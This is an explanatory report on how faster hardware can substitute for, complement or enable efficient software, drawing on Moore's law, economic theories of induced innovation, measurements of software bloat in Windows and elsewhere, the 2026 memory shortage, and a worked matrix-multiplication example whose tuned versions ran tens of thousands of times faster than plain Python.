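# Faster hardware as a substitute for efficient software, in computing and in AI

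## How faster hardware can take the place of software work

A program's running time depends on how many operations it carries out and how fast the machine carries them out. Programmers can reduce the number of operations by finding a better method or writing the same method with more care, while chip makers can make the machine faster. For several decades, users got the chip makers' gains for little more than the price of a new computer. Before 2000, according to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020), a computational scientist who wanted a machine more than twice as fast only had to wait two years.

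Optimisation is work that makes a program do the same job with less time, memory or money. If a programmer spends two years doubling a program's speed, and the next computer would have doubled it anyway, the two years seem badly spent. This suggests that hardware progress weakens the incentive to optimise and that software grows more wasteful as machines improve, a complaint programmers call Wirth's law. The claim has a newer form in artificial intelligence, where laboratories buy far more chips each year but also need less computation each year to reach any given result. It is not obvious whether the abundance of chips held back those efficiency gains, produced them, or simply grew alongside them.

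### Moore's law, compute and the size of a gain

The hardware trend is usually called Moore's law, though people use that name for several different trends. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Both forecasts were about the number of components, not speed. Mollick (2006) found a different version in many technical and popular publications, in which chip performance doubles every 18 months. The choice of version affects any calculation that uses it, because doubling every two years means growth of 41% a year, while doubling every 18 months means 59%.

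For AI chips, the current figure lies between those two. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI, estimates that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. It hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers turned to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. These numbers use each chip's theoretical peak speed. Real programs reach only a fraction of that peak, which engineers call utilisation, and optimisation often aims to raise it.

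Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. Most estimates of it also include the effect of better training data, which is why Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress".

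*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for comparing improvements. It is the factor by which an old method's compute would have to grow to match a new method's result. In an invented example, a laboratory trains a model by the old method with 100 units of compute, and the model scores 60% on a test. The new method scores 70% with the same compute. The old method would need 500 units to score 70%, so the compute-equivalent gain is 500 divided by 100, or 5. The comparison is fair only if the laboratory uses its compute as efficiently as possible at every step, because waste in the old method would make the new method's gain look larger than it is.

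Davidson and colleagues applied the idea to Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20, while the extra training used about 0.1% of the original compute. Davidson and colleagues warn that such enhancements are often narrow, whereas more training compute tends to improve performance generally.

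Researchers call the gain multiplied by the physical compute "effective compute". In the invented example, 100 units of physical compute and a gain of 5 make 500 units of effective compute. This calculation is convenient, but it treats a method five times as good and a cluster five times as large as equivalent. They are equivalent only if the gain stays constant as compute changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute because some gains grow with scale. The calculation also doesn't show how the gain of 5 came about.

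### Three relations between hardware and efficiency

A company with a slow program can rewrite it or buy a faster machine, and if it buys the machine, it never does the rewrite. Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one reduces the need for the other. If substitution dominates, we should expect people to neglect efficiency while hardware improves quickly and return to it when hardware progress slows.

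Hardware can also make efficiency work more valuable. An engineer who makes a program need 10% fewer chips frees one chip on a cluster of ten and 10,000 chips on a cluster of 100,000, though the work may be much the same in both cases. Hardware and efficiency work are then complements, meaning that more of one makes the other worth more, so one would expect more optimisation as clusters grow, rather than less.

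Faster hardware can also make better algorithms discoverable or usable, regardless of anyone's incentives. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, noted in *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) that an application built for one generation of computers may be impractical, or not run at all, on a machine one-tenth as fast. Algorithms can be impractical on slower machines for the same reason. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* distinguishes progress that comes from theoretical insight from two kinds of algorithmic progress that depend on hardware: insights that help only once machines are large enough, and improvements that researchers find by running many experiments, each of which uses compute. The essay credits the economist Robin Hanson with observing that either of these two kinds would make algorithms keep pace with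 hardware, but it recommends only tentative belief in the idea.

All three relations can hold inside one organisation. A laboratory may leave its small data-processing scripts slow because the machines are fast enough, pay a team to speed up its main training program because that program occupies thousands of chips, and use the same chips to try out new model designs. A measured gain of 5 is compatible with any of the three relations, and so is a long period in which hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates. Such a period could also result from a growing budget that pays for both chips and researchers. Telling the relations apart requires evidence of how people responded when hardware became cheaper or scarcer, or experiments that run old methods on new machines.

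### When waiting beats working

The purest form of substitution is to do nothing and wait for faster hardware. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), by five astronomers at the University of Arizona, works out when waiting is worthwhile for a scientist who has a fixed budget and one large calculation to finish, and who can choose when to buy the computer. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

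Suppose the speed that a fixed sum buys doubles every 18 months. Let N be the number of months the calculation would take on today's machine. A scientist who waits s months gets a machine 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the whole business, waiting included, takes

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Each extra month of waiting costs one month and shortens the run. At the outset the run shrinks by N × (ln 2)/18 months for each month of delay. This exceeds one month only if N is greater than 18/ln 2, which is about 26. A job of less than 26 months should therefore start at once. For a longer job the total is smallest when the month lost and the running time saved are equal, and that happens at a wait of

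s = 26 × ln(N/26) months.

If the scientist waits the optimal time before starting, the run takes 26 months, however large the job. For a job that would take 41.2 months if started immediately, the best wait is a year. The scientist then finishes after a total of 38 months, about three and a quarter months sooner. For a job that would take 100 months, the best wait is 35 months and the total is 61, a saving of more than three years.

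Near the threshold the choice hardly matters. With a job of 40 months, a scientist can start today, or go to the beach for about two years and then buy a computer, and finish at roughly the same time. The best plan lies between the two, at a wait of about 11 months, and it gains a little under three months. (The paper's text gives five months as the gain from a ten-month wait, which does not agree with its own formula.)

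Gottbrath and colleagues compare waiting with starting at once and leave out the option of improving the program. Their assumption about hardware supplies a yardstick for that too. Waiting delivers a k-fold speed-up after 18 × log2(k) months:

| Speed-up | Months of waiting |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 5 |
| 2 times | 18 |
| 10 times | 60 |
| 100 times | 120 |

If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, a programmer who needs two years to double a program's speed would get the same gain sooner by waiting for a new computer. One who makes the program ten times as fast in six months is four and a half years ahead of the hardware. Hardware progress at this rate therefore mostly discourages small or slow improvements and leaves a strong case for large ones.

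Even so, the yardstick overstates the benefit of waiting, because hardware keeps improving while the programmer works, and the two gains multiply. If a year of work made the program for the 100-month job ten times as fast, the job would then take 10 months on the old machine and a little over 6 on a new one. It would be finished after about 18 months in total, compared with 61 by waiting alone. Optimisation can also help with jobs that are too short to be worth delaying. If three months of work halve the running time of a 12-month job, it finishes in nine months in total.

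The argument also depends on hardware improving on schedule. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for AI chips, the threshold for waiting rises from 26 months to about 30, and a tenfold gain takes nearly six years. These figures reflect averages over several years of purchases, and the price of renting a chip can rise in the meantime. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report by 정 (2026), put the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, at $3.28 in early September 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Companies that could not get enough of the newest chips had turned to old ones. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an oversupply. Someone who put off a job in August in the hope of cheaper compute would have paid more in September, but perhaps less by December.

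### What a saving is worth

Most important programs run repeatedly, so for them it is more useful to ask how much a lasting saving is worth. The arithmetic below is original to this report.

Suppose an optimisation removes a fixed share of the compute that a program uses, and at today's prices and today's level of use this saves S dollars a year. Let the price of compute fall at a continuous rate g, let use grow at a rate w, and let r be the discount rate, the rate at which the owner marks down money that arrives later. After t years the yearly saving is S × e^((w−g)t). Discounting it and adding up all future years gives

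V = S / (r + g − w),

as long as r + g is larger than w. If w is larger, the savings grow faster than the discount rate shrinks them and the sum has no limit. It then makes sense to count only a set number of years, T, after which a new program replaces the old one:

V = S × (e^((w−g−r)T) − 1) / (w − g − r).

The table gives the value of a saving as a multiple of S, with a discount rate of 5%.

| Price and use of compute | All future years | First three years |
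|---|---|---|
| Price constant, use constant | 20 | 2.8 |
| Price halves every 18 months, use constant | 2 | 1.5 |
| Price halves every 18 months, use grows to match | 20 | 2.8 |
| Total bill triples every year | no limit | 21 |

If use stays constant and hardware prices halve every 18 months, the value of a permanent saving falls from 20 years' worth to about 2, which greatly weakens the incentive to make software efficient. The effect is much smaller for short-lived software. Over three years, the value falls only from 2.8 years' worth to 1.5, because most of the savings lost in the permanent case would have come after the program was no longer in use.

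But cheaper hardware weakens the incentive to make software efficient only if people respond by spending less on computing. If use grows as fast as prices fall, the bill stays level and the incentive doesn't weaken. If the bill triples every year, three years of savings from more efficient software come to about 21 times today's yearly saving, however fast the price of each operation is falling.

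The incentive to optimise depends on the size of the compute bill as well as on its growth and the price of compute, because the cost of the work does not rise in proportion to the bill. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and needs a year to cut a program's compute by 10%. With constant prices and use, the work pays for itself if the compute bill is more than $100,000 a year. If prices halve every 18 months, the bill has to be more than about $1 million a year. That tenfold rise in the threshold would rule out the job at many small firms. It would matter little to an organisation that spends $1 billion a year on compute, where a 1% cut saves $10 million in the first year and is worth close to $20 million in all, even if prices halve every 18 months and use stays constant.

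On current figures, the largest AI training runs fall near the bottom row of the table. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable ones at any time, grows 5 times a year, and the cost of training them grows 3.5 times a year. At 3.5 times a year, three years of savings are worth about 30 times the first year's. This estimate depends on the improvement saving the same share of a much larger run, which is a strong assumption in a field that often changes its methods. It also applies only to the most expensive models. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. With performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, this implies that spending on chips rises by about 70% a year, which would make three years of savings worth between six and seven times the first year's. Both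 cases are far from constant use, where optimisation looks like a poor investment.

### Induced innovation

Economists have studied a general version of this problem since the 1930s. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that a change in the relative prices of factors of production, such as labour and machinery, prompts invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". This idea is called induced innovation. Applied to computing, it predicts that as chips become cheap relative to programmers' wages, inventors will look for ways to save programmers' time, even if those ways use more machine time.

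Later work made Hicks's remark precise, and the total bill reappeared in the process. In the models of the 1960s that Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, reconstructs, a firm weighs a 1% improvement in the productivity of a factor by that factor's share of income, which for a firm amounts to its share of costs. If compute makes up 2% of a firm's costs, using 10% less of it trims the total by 0.2%. If compute makes up 60%, the same saving trims the total by 6%. Acemoglu's objection to these models was that nobody in them invents for profit. He put in companies that develop new technology and sell it to the firms that use a factor, and found that the value of such a technology is

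V = β × p^(1/β) × Z / r,

where Z is the quantity of the factor, p is the price of the goods it helps to make, r is the interest rate and β is a constant between 0 and 1. As in the formula for a saving, a yearly return stands over a discount rate.

The formula includes a price effect through p, since inventors gain more from technologies that make expensive goods. This favours scarce factors, as Hicks expected. It also includes a market-size effect through Z, since a technology that works with an abundant factor has more customers. Cheaper and more plentiful chips lower p and raise Z, so the two effects work in opposite directions. In Acemoglu (2002), *Directed Technical Change*, the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily users shift from one factor to another when relative prices change, determines which effect is stronger. If it is above one, the market-size effect is stronger.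 Users buy so many of the cheaper chips that compute takes a larger share of spending, and inventors put more effort into making compute productive. If it is below one, compute's share falls and inventors shift their effort to other factors.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity between compute and labour for research inside AI companies, using yearly data on individual firms. The result depends on how compute is measured. When it is measured as a raw quantity, the elasticity is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers' labour strong substitutes. When it is measured as the number of experiments close in size to a frontier model, the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other. Both results reflect the same fall in wages as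 a share of research spending. Raw compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, so the falling share suggests that firms are replacing labour with compute. Near-frontier experiments have become more expensive, because models have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. In that case, the falling share suggests that firms cannot do without the experiments and pay whatever they cost.

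*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) judges these findings inconclusive, because nobody knows whether experiments must get larger as models do to remain useful. It suggests running randomised trials inside laboratories or, more cheaply, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The estimates also cover all research labour, not just work on efficiency.

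Scarcity does not always encourage invention either. Economic historians have long debated whether a shortage of workers made nineteenth-century America mechanise faster than Britain. Acemoglu (2009), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, showed that a shortage of labour encourages technological advance if the technology reduces the value of an additional worker, and discourages it if the technology increases that value. If chips are scarce instead of workers, the effect depends on what their owner wants. A bank that must process a fixed number of payments each night needs fewer chips once its software improves, so a shortage of chips gives it a reason to improve the software. A laboratory that wants to train the most capable model it can may find that better software makes each additional chip more useful. A shortage could then give it less reason to improve its software,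 even though the lack of compute would hold it back more.

Evidence from outside computing partly supports Hicks. In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1998), Newell, Jaffe and Stavins studied the energy efficiency of household durables over two decades. They associated between a quarter and a half of the improvement in the models on offer with the rise in energy prices after 1973, and a sizeable part of the rest appeared to be unrelated to prices or regulation. In the published version (1999), the overall rate of innovation was independent of energy prices, but its direction followed them for only some products. Manufacturers responded more strongly to energy prices once the law required labels showing how much energy a product used. An appliance maker does not pay for the electricity its products use, so it has little reason to reduce that use unless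 customers can see the difference in the shop. Software sellers are in much the same position, but their programs carry no such labels.

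## Personal-computer software from 1975 to 2008

In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the programming language Pascal, complained that programs had grown much faster than their usefulness. About 25 years earlier, an interactive text editor could run in as little as 8,000 bytes of storage. Text editors in 1995 needed a hundred times as much, though their basic functions were still inserting, deleting and moving text. Wirth thought modern software would be unusable if hardware had not become a thousand times faster.

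In the essay, Wirth repeated a remark he credited to Martin Reiser: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." This is Wirth's law. Taken literally, it means that users wait longer every year for the same task, despite better machines. Under *Gates's Law*, a programmers' joke at Microsoft's expense, the speed of software halves every 18 months, which cancels the hardware gain and leaves the wait unchanged. The weaker claim that software absorbs much of the gain is easier to defend than either law. Wirth offered his law with some humour and said that such general statements can be neither proved nor refuted.

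According to Wirth, hardware only made customers willing to put up with large programs. Vendors wrote them because they adopted almost any feature that users asked for and were under pressure to release quickly, since the first product on the market usually beat a better one that arrived later. Wirth thought this time pressure was probably the main cause. To show that small systems were still possible, he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote Oberon, a complete workstation system, within three years. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes, though the basic system had no pictures or icons.

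### Where the speed went

In the Microsoft Research report *Spending Moore's Dividend*, Larus (2008) tried to trace how software had used three decades of faster processors. The best scores of single-processor PCs on a standard set of programs that work mainly with whole numbers rose 52-fold over roughly a decade. Doubling every two years would have produced a 57-fold rise, which implies that the period was nearly 12 years and that scores grew about 40% a year.

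Larus compared this with two measures of the size of Windows. The processor speed and memory that Microsoft recommended for each version grew at about the same rate as Moore's law, and the recommended disk space grew faster. The source code grew more slowly. It quadrupled between Windows 3.1 and Windows 95, but Vista had only 1.46 times as many lines as XP, which came out about five years earlier. Doubling every two years would have made Vista's code more than five times as long as XP's. Windows therefore came to need much more processor speed, memory and disk space per line of code.

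The recommended configuration is an imperfect measure of what a program needs, because Microsoft chose it with customers in mind. Larus noted that developers wanted to raise the minimum, while marketing wanted to keep it low so that more people could buy the product. Such a compromise would tend to track the computers people owned, even if Windows used hardware with perfect efficiency.

Larus's small experiments give more direct evidence. He wrote the customary first program, which displays "Hello World", in C, a low-level language from the 1970s, and in C#, a newer language that manages memory automatically. The C version used 1.3 megabytes of memory and the C# version 6.7, about five times as much. For the journal version of *Spending Moore's Dividend*, he also measured the computing resources needed to display the words in a plain text console and in a pop-up window. The table shows the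 results relative to the case that used the least.

| Language | Text console | Pop-up window |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 1 | 21 |
| C# | 1.5 | 46 |

The window added far more overhead than the newer language did, but users could see it and presumably wanted it. A benefit of that kind is harder to find in another of Larus's examples, which comes from Mitchell and colleagues' study of a sample business application. The application received a date in SOAP, a text format for messages between programs, and had to convert it into a date object in the language Java. The conversion took 268 method calls (requests to run a small piece of code) and created 70 objects in memory. Programmers had built such applications from general-purpose components that were easy to use but not optimised for the task.

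Larus described these changes as a cycle. Faster processors let vendors add features, and more features required larger teams. Large teams working on complicated programs wanted higher-level languages and ready-made libraries, which hide the details of the machine. Programs written that way ran more slowly, so users wanted faster processors. Nathan Myhrvold, once Microsoft's chief technology officer, had already suggested that software growth makes Moore's law possible because it is why people buy new computers.

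### Why programmers stopped tuning

In the 1970s Bill Gates shortened a prompt in his BASIC for the Altair, an early home computer, from "READY" to "OK" to save a few bytes of memory. By 2008 no developer would have noticed such a saving, and Larus thought this quite right. He was more concerned about a general change in attitude. Developers usually put off optimisation until a program was nearly complete, and they stopped once it ran acceptably on a baseline machine, even if further tuning could have halved its use of resources. Larus called the practice reasonable, but he thought it guaranteed that each release would use up the speed gained from newer hardware, with "developers happy to let chip designers assume the burden of good performance".

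Suppose a team wants a command to finish within one second on the baseline machine, but the first draft takes four seconds. The team has to make the code four times as efficient. Some years later, the baseline machine is four times as fast, so a similar draft finishes in one second and the team ships it without tuning. The user waits one second in both cases, but the second program does four times as much computation.

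This is substitution in the sense of the previous section. It can explain why waiting times stay level for years, but it doesn't show how much of the speed was wasted. A program that comes to use twice the resources it needs cancels only one doubling of hardware speed. For neglect alone to absorb a 52-fold gain, the efficiency of programs would have to halve nearly six times. It seems more likely that features, larger data and extra layers of software used a good part of the gain.

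Larus also gave causes that limited programmers' ability to tune software, rather than their willingness. A program's speed depends on how its parts interact, so a developer in a large team can rarely judge or improve one contribution's effect on it. Programmers could once estimate a program's running time by counting instructions, but later processors kept recently used data in small, fast memories called caches and carried out instructions out of order, which made the time much harder to predict.

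Hardware progress also led to these causes, so it made code harder to tune as well as less worth tuning. Large teams are part of Larus's cycle, and chip makers added caches because processors had improved faster than main memory, whose access time improved by only about 7% a year.

### Compilers and Proebsting's law

Programmers who wrote in high-level languages left much of the tuning to the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Compilers generally tune code well, but they cannot make up for a bad algorithm or a slow disk. They also improved slowly. In 1998 Todd Proebsting proposed that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year.

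Proebsting suggested compiling a program with and without the compiler's optimisations, comparing the running times, and spreading the gain over the years of research that produced it. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, did this on a workstation with a standard set of benchmarks. Optimisation made integer programs 3.3 times as fast on average and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Spread over the 45 years since 1955, those gains are a little under 3% a year for integer programs and just under 5% for scientific ones. Scott put hardware progress at 60% a year. At that rate, two and a half years of new machines match 45 years of compiler research on integer programs.

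The test probably understates what compilers achieved, because Scott's C compiler still made some improvements with optimisation switched off. But a comparison of old and new compilers gave an even lower figure. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, compared versions of the LLVM compiler from 2010 and 2020 on a library for processing 3D models. The newer version produced code that was usually 10–20% faster, but took about twice as long to compile. At that rate, the speed of compiled code doubles about every 50 years. The library's author had already tuned it by hand, so ordinary code might have gained more.

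In line with the incentive argument, Proebsting suggested that programming-language researchers should perhaps leave optimisation and work on programmers' productivity instead. The computer scientist Bill Pugh replied that nobody would give up a readily available 3.3-fold speed-up, and that optimisation research is especially useful when it makes high-level languages fast enough to use. On Pugh's view, some of the compilers' gains went into easier programming, which a test of running speed does not measure.

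### What users and developers got in return

Parnas (1996), in *Why software jewels are rare*, replied to Wirth that icons and overlapping windows, which Wirth had called inessential, were useful to people whose work was often interrupted. He added that customers wanted new programs to open their old files and work with their existing printers. As an example from their correspondence, Parnas described asking for an English version of one of Wirth's articles. Wirth could offer him a paper copy or unformatted text, while most of their colleagues exchanged formatted documents over networks. Parnas wrote that the code for such formats may look like fat, but that others would consider it useful.

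Parnas had also seen how scarce hardware can limit software design. His team tried to rewrite the flight program of the US Navy's A-7E aircraft in a clean form that could run on other computers, but failed because they could not fit it into the machine's very small memory. The existing program fit because its programmers had assigned the processor's registers (its few internal storage slots) by hand and had given up on moving the code to other machines. More capable hardware would have allowed a program that was easier to maintain, a benefit that comparisons of running times do not measure.

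*Spending Moore's Dividend* gives its fullest accounting for the Windows print spooler, which prepares documents for printing. The spooler's design had changed little since Windows 95, so one might have expected it to run 50 times faster by 2008, but it did not. Oliver Foehr, a Microsoft developer, estimated that new functions, mainly security and notifications, had slowed it by a factor of 1.5 to 4, and more capable printer drivers by another factor of 2, for a combined factor of 3 to 8. A page image had also grown from 1 megabyte to 96, because printers had moved from black dots at 300 per inch to full colour at 600. This growth in data, which gave users better prints, exceeded the growth in processor speed.

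Security checks also slowed software. In Singularity, an experimental Microsoft operating system, checks that prevent a common class of memory errors added about 4.5% to running time. Larus pointed out that nobody could handcraft a modern system the way programmers did for machines with 4 kilobytes of memory. High-level languages and libraries saved programmers effort but made programs slower, a trade that Hicks's theory of induced innovation would predict. Larus could not say how much of the gain from faster hardware went to each of features, easier development and carelessness. He called his explanations hypotheses because nobody had systematically measured the resources software used over the years.

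### Later measurements of bloat and delay

Researchers have since measured a kind of bloat that doesn't benefit users: libraries that a project includes but never uses. Modern programs rely on libraries written by other people, called dependencies. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Bloated Java Dependencies* (2021) followed 435 open-source Java projects through 31,515 versions of their dependency lists. Unused dependencies increased over time and were very likely to remain unused in later versions. A software bot kept updating some of them. However, unused libraries mostly take up space and maintenance time, so this is weak evidence about speed. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024), a tribute to Wirth, criticizes 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs. It also blames the amount of code for poor security, which complicates the claim that extra computation made software safer.

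Wirth's law does hold in its literal form for one very simple task. Luu (2017), in *input lag*, used a high-speed camera to time how long computers take to show a character after someone presses a key. Ink & Switch's *Slow Software* combines some of these results with its own:

| Computer | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Apple IIe | 30 |
| Commodore PET 4016 | 60 |
| iMac G4 | 70 |
| MacBook Pro (2014) | 100 |
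| PowerSpec G405 with Linux | 170 |
| Symbolics 3620 | 300 |

The Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, responded more than three times as fast as the 2014 laptop. But the slowest machine in the table, the Symbolics, also dates from the 1980s.

Careless programming accounts for only part of this delay. Luu found that the Apple checked its keyboard 556 times a second, compared with 100 to 200 times for many modern keyboards. A modern system then passes the keypress between several programs, stores finished images in buffers and waits for the screen to refresh. On one gaming computer, raising the refresh rate from 24 to 165 times a second cut the delay by 90 milliseconds, about five times what the shorter wait for a refresh would explain. Luu inferred that the system was holding back two or more complete images. The processor may need only a few milliseconds for the whole sequence,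 so a faster one would hardly help. Much of the complexity also has a use, such as running many programs at once or letting users customise their keyboards.

On the web, the extra work often serves someone other than the user. When Ink & Switch loaded a *Washington Post* article of about 500 words, the page took 4.4 seconds to load and made hundreds of requests to servers, many of them for advertising and tracking. Better code could shorten the wait, but the publisher chose to include the advertising and tracking.

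### Dearer memory in 2026

Larus expected that once single processors stopped getting much faster, developers would economise and vendors would drop old features to make room for new ones. A shortage of memory chips, which AI data centres have been buying in bulk, has since tested this more directly. Cheap smartphones often had 6 to 8 gigabytes of memory before the shortage, but many manufacturers have since gone down to 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google clamps down on Android app RAM usage amid AI memory crisis* (August 2026). Google responded with memory limits for Android apps and gave developers until February 2027 to adapt. The system will slow down or close an app that exceeds its limit.

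Microsoft has changed its priorities too. Morales (2026), in *Microsoft vows to make Windows 11 fly on 8GB RAM*, linked the company's work on memory use to the shortage and to the return of laptops with 8 gigabytes. In October, Holwerda (2026), in *Microsoft claims it's optimising Windows for 8GB of RAM*, cited an admission by the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, that the rising cost of memory was behind this work. The chat company Discord is replacing a desktop app built on Electron, which packages a web browser with each program. The new app is written in the language Rust and uses less memory and power. Windows Central's *The RAM shortage is forcing Microsoft to optimize Windows 11* (November 2026) observed that developers had felt less pressure to optimise while memory was cheap and many owners could add more.

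This is good evidence for substitution because companies began to save a resource soon after its price rose, and Microsoft stated the reason explicitly. It also fits Larus's account of tuning. When the baseline machine gets smaller, a program that ran acceptably before may no longer do so, and somebody has to fix it. Discord's case is less clear, since a company might rewrite a slow app for other reasons. Google's intervention also suggests that high prices may not be enough on their own, because developers don't pay for the memory in their users' phones. The risk of having an app shut down for exceeding a memory limit gives them a reason to use less.

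## Matrix multiplication: how much speed was left unused

Larus had no measurements of how much speed programmers had given up, but *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) measured it for one short program. The program multiplied two matrices, or grids of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The first version was a few lines of Python, a language that is popular because it is easy to write, and later versions suited the machine better. The last version ran 62,806 times as fast as the first on the same computer. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, a gain of that size would take 24 years.

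To get one entry of the product, the program multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, number by number, and adds up the results. With nearly 17 million entries, this comes to about 137 billion floating-point operations. The tuned versions do the same arithmetic as the Python one, so the whole speedup comes from using the hardware more fully.

### From Python to vector instructions

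In the MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) gave running times for a separate run of the same problem on a rented Amazon server. The server had 18 processor cores, each of which can run its own stream of instructions.

| Version | Seconds | Speed-up over Python | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 18 | 0.014% |
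| Loops reordered | 178 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation | 55 | 385 | 0.3% |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Tiling | 1.79 | 11,772 | 9.2% |
| Divide and conquer | 1.30 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions, by compiler | 0.70 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions, by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 | 41.7% |
| Intel's own library | 0.41 | 51,497 | 40.1% |

The Python program took almost six hours because an interpreter reads, decodes and executes each statement every time the program reaches it. A C compiler translates the program into machine code once, before it runs. Java programs start out interpreted, and the system then compiles the parts that run often.

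The first C version still used a tiny share of the machine's speed, largely because the processor was waiting for data. Processors fetch memory in blocks, which on this machine held eight numbers each, and keep recent blocks in the cache. C stores a matrix row by row, so a loop that moves along a row uses all eight numbers in a block, while a loop that moves down a column uses one and then jumps 4,096 numbers ahead. The program has three nested loops, and their order does not affect the answer. Swapping two of them cut the time from 1,156 seconds to 178, and the worst order took 3,057. Switching on the compiler's optimisations then made the program a little over 3 times faster, much like the average gain Scott had measured for integer programs.

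The program had so far used one of 18 cores. Leiserson divided the outermost loop among all of them, so that each core computed its own rows of the product, and the program ran almost 18 times as fast. With the innermost loop divided instead, it took 532 seconds, nearly ten times as long as on a single core, because each piece of work was too small to be worth distributing.

The next two steps made better use of the cache. The first, tiling, computes the product in square blocks instead of row by row. One row of the product has 4,096 entries, and computing it takes about 16.8 million memory accesses because the program reads the entire second matrix. A 64-by-64 block also has 4,096 entries but depends on only 64 rows and 64 columns, so it takes about 530,000 accesses. The second step, divide-and-conquer, splits the matrices into quarters, and those into quarters again, so that some block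 size suits each of the processor's several caches. When Leiserson let the splitting go too far, the program took 94 seconds, mostly on function calls. When the splitting stopped at 32-by-32 blocks, it took 1.3 seconds.

Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. Compilers use the newest ones only on request, because many machines lack them. Requesting them nearly halved the running time. Choosing the instructions by hand and rearranging the data nearly halved it again.

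*A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) gives the steps of the version that Leiserson and colleagues published. C was 47 times as fast as Python, and parallel loops raised the speedup to 366, better use of memory to 6,727, and vector instructions to 62,806. Parallel loops gave a factor of only 8, compared with 18 in the lecture. They were added before the memory improvements, and extra cores probably help less while they are all waiting for data.

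### Why the slack lasted

The example is hard to read as a measure of waste because Intel's library, in the last row of the table, does the multiplication in 0.41 seconds, and a programmer can call it without knowing anything about caches. Hennessy and Patterson concede that one would expect programmers to use such a library and that the example exaggerates the usual gap. They still think many programs could run 100 to 1,000 times as fast, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

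Most programs have no library that does their whole job, and their owners often have better uses for a programmer's time. When Leiserson asked students what matters more than performance, the first two answers were deadlines and cost. In the lecture, he described programmers as trading performance for clarity, reliability and other things they want, which fits Larus's account of their habits. The National Academies pointed out that personal computers are idle nearly all the time. Tuning a program on such a machine mostly frees computing time that would go unused, although it can shorten users' waits.

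Small losses of efficiency also accumulate unnoticed. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, the computer science laboratory's article about the 2020 paper, describes how programmers adapt existing code to new problems. They might, for example, use a program that recognises thousands of words to recognise a spoken "yes" or "no". If each such shortcut is 80% as efficient as custom code, one hardly matters, but twenty in succession leave only 0.8^20, or about 1%, of the efficiency.

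### After clock speeds stopped rising

Until about 2004, an unchanged program ran faster on each new processor, mainly because clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, kept rising. Smaller transistors used less power, so engineers could fit more of them into the same area and run them faster without overheating the chip, a relation called Dennard scaling. In Leiserson's comparison of Apple computers sold at similar prices, the Apple II of 1977 ran at 1 megahertz and the Power Macintosh G5 of 2004 ran at 1,800. Power per transistor then stopped falling fast enough to keep raising clock speeds without producing too much heat. The server in the matrix example, about ten years newer than the G5, ran at 2,900 megahertz, only 1.6 times as fast.

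Chip makers still had more transistors each year, and they used them to add cores and widen vector units. A program written for one core gains nothing from the other 17. In the lecture's table, parallel loops and the two vector steps account for a factor of about 59, and the other steps for about 900. The division is rough, since compilers use some vector instructions automatically, but it suggests that part of the unused speed arose only when chip makers changed how they made chips faster.

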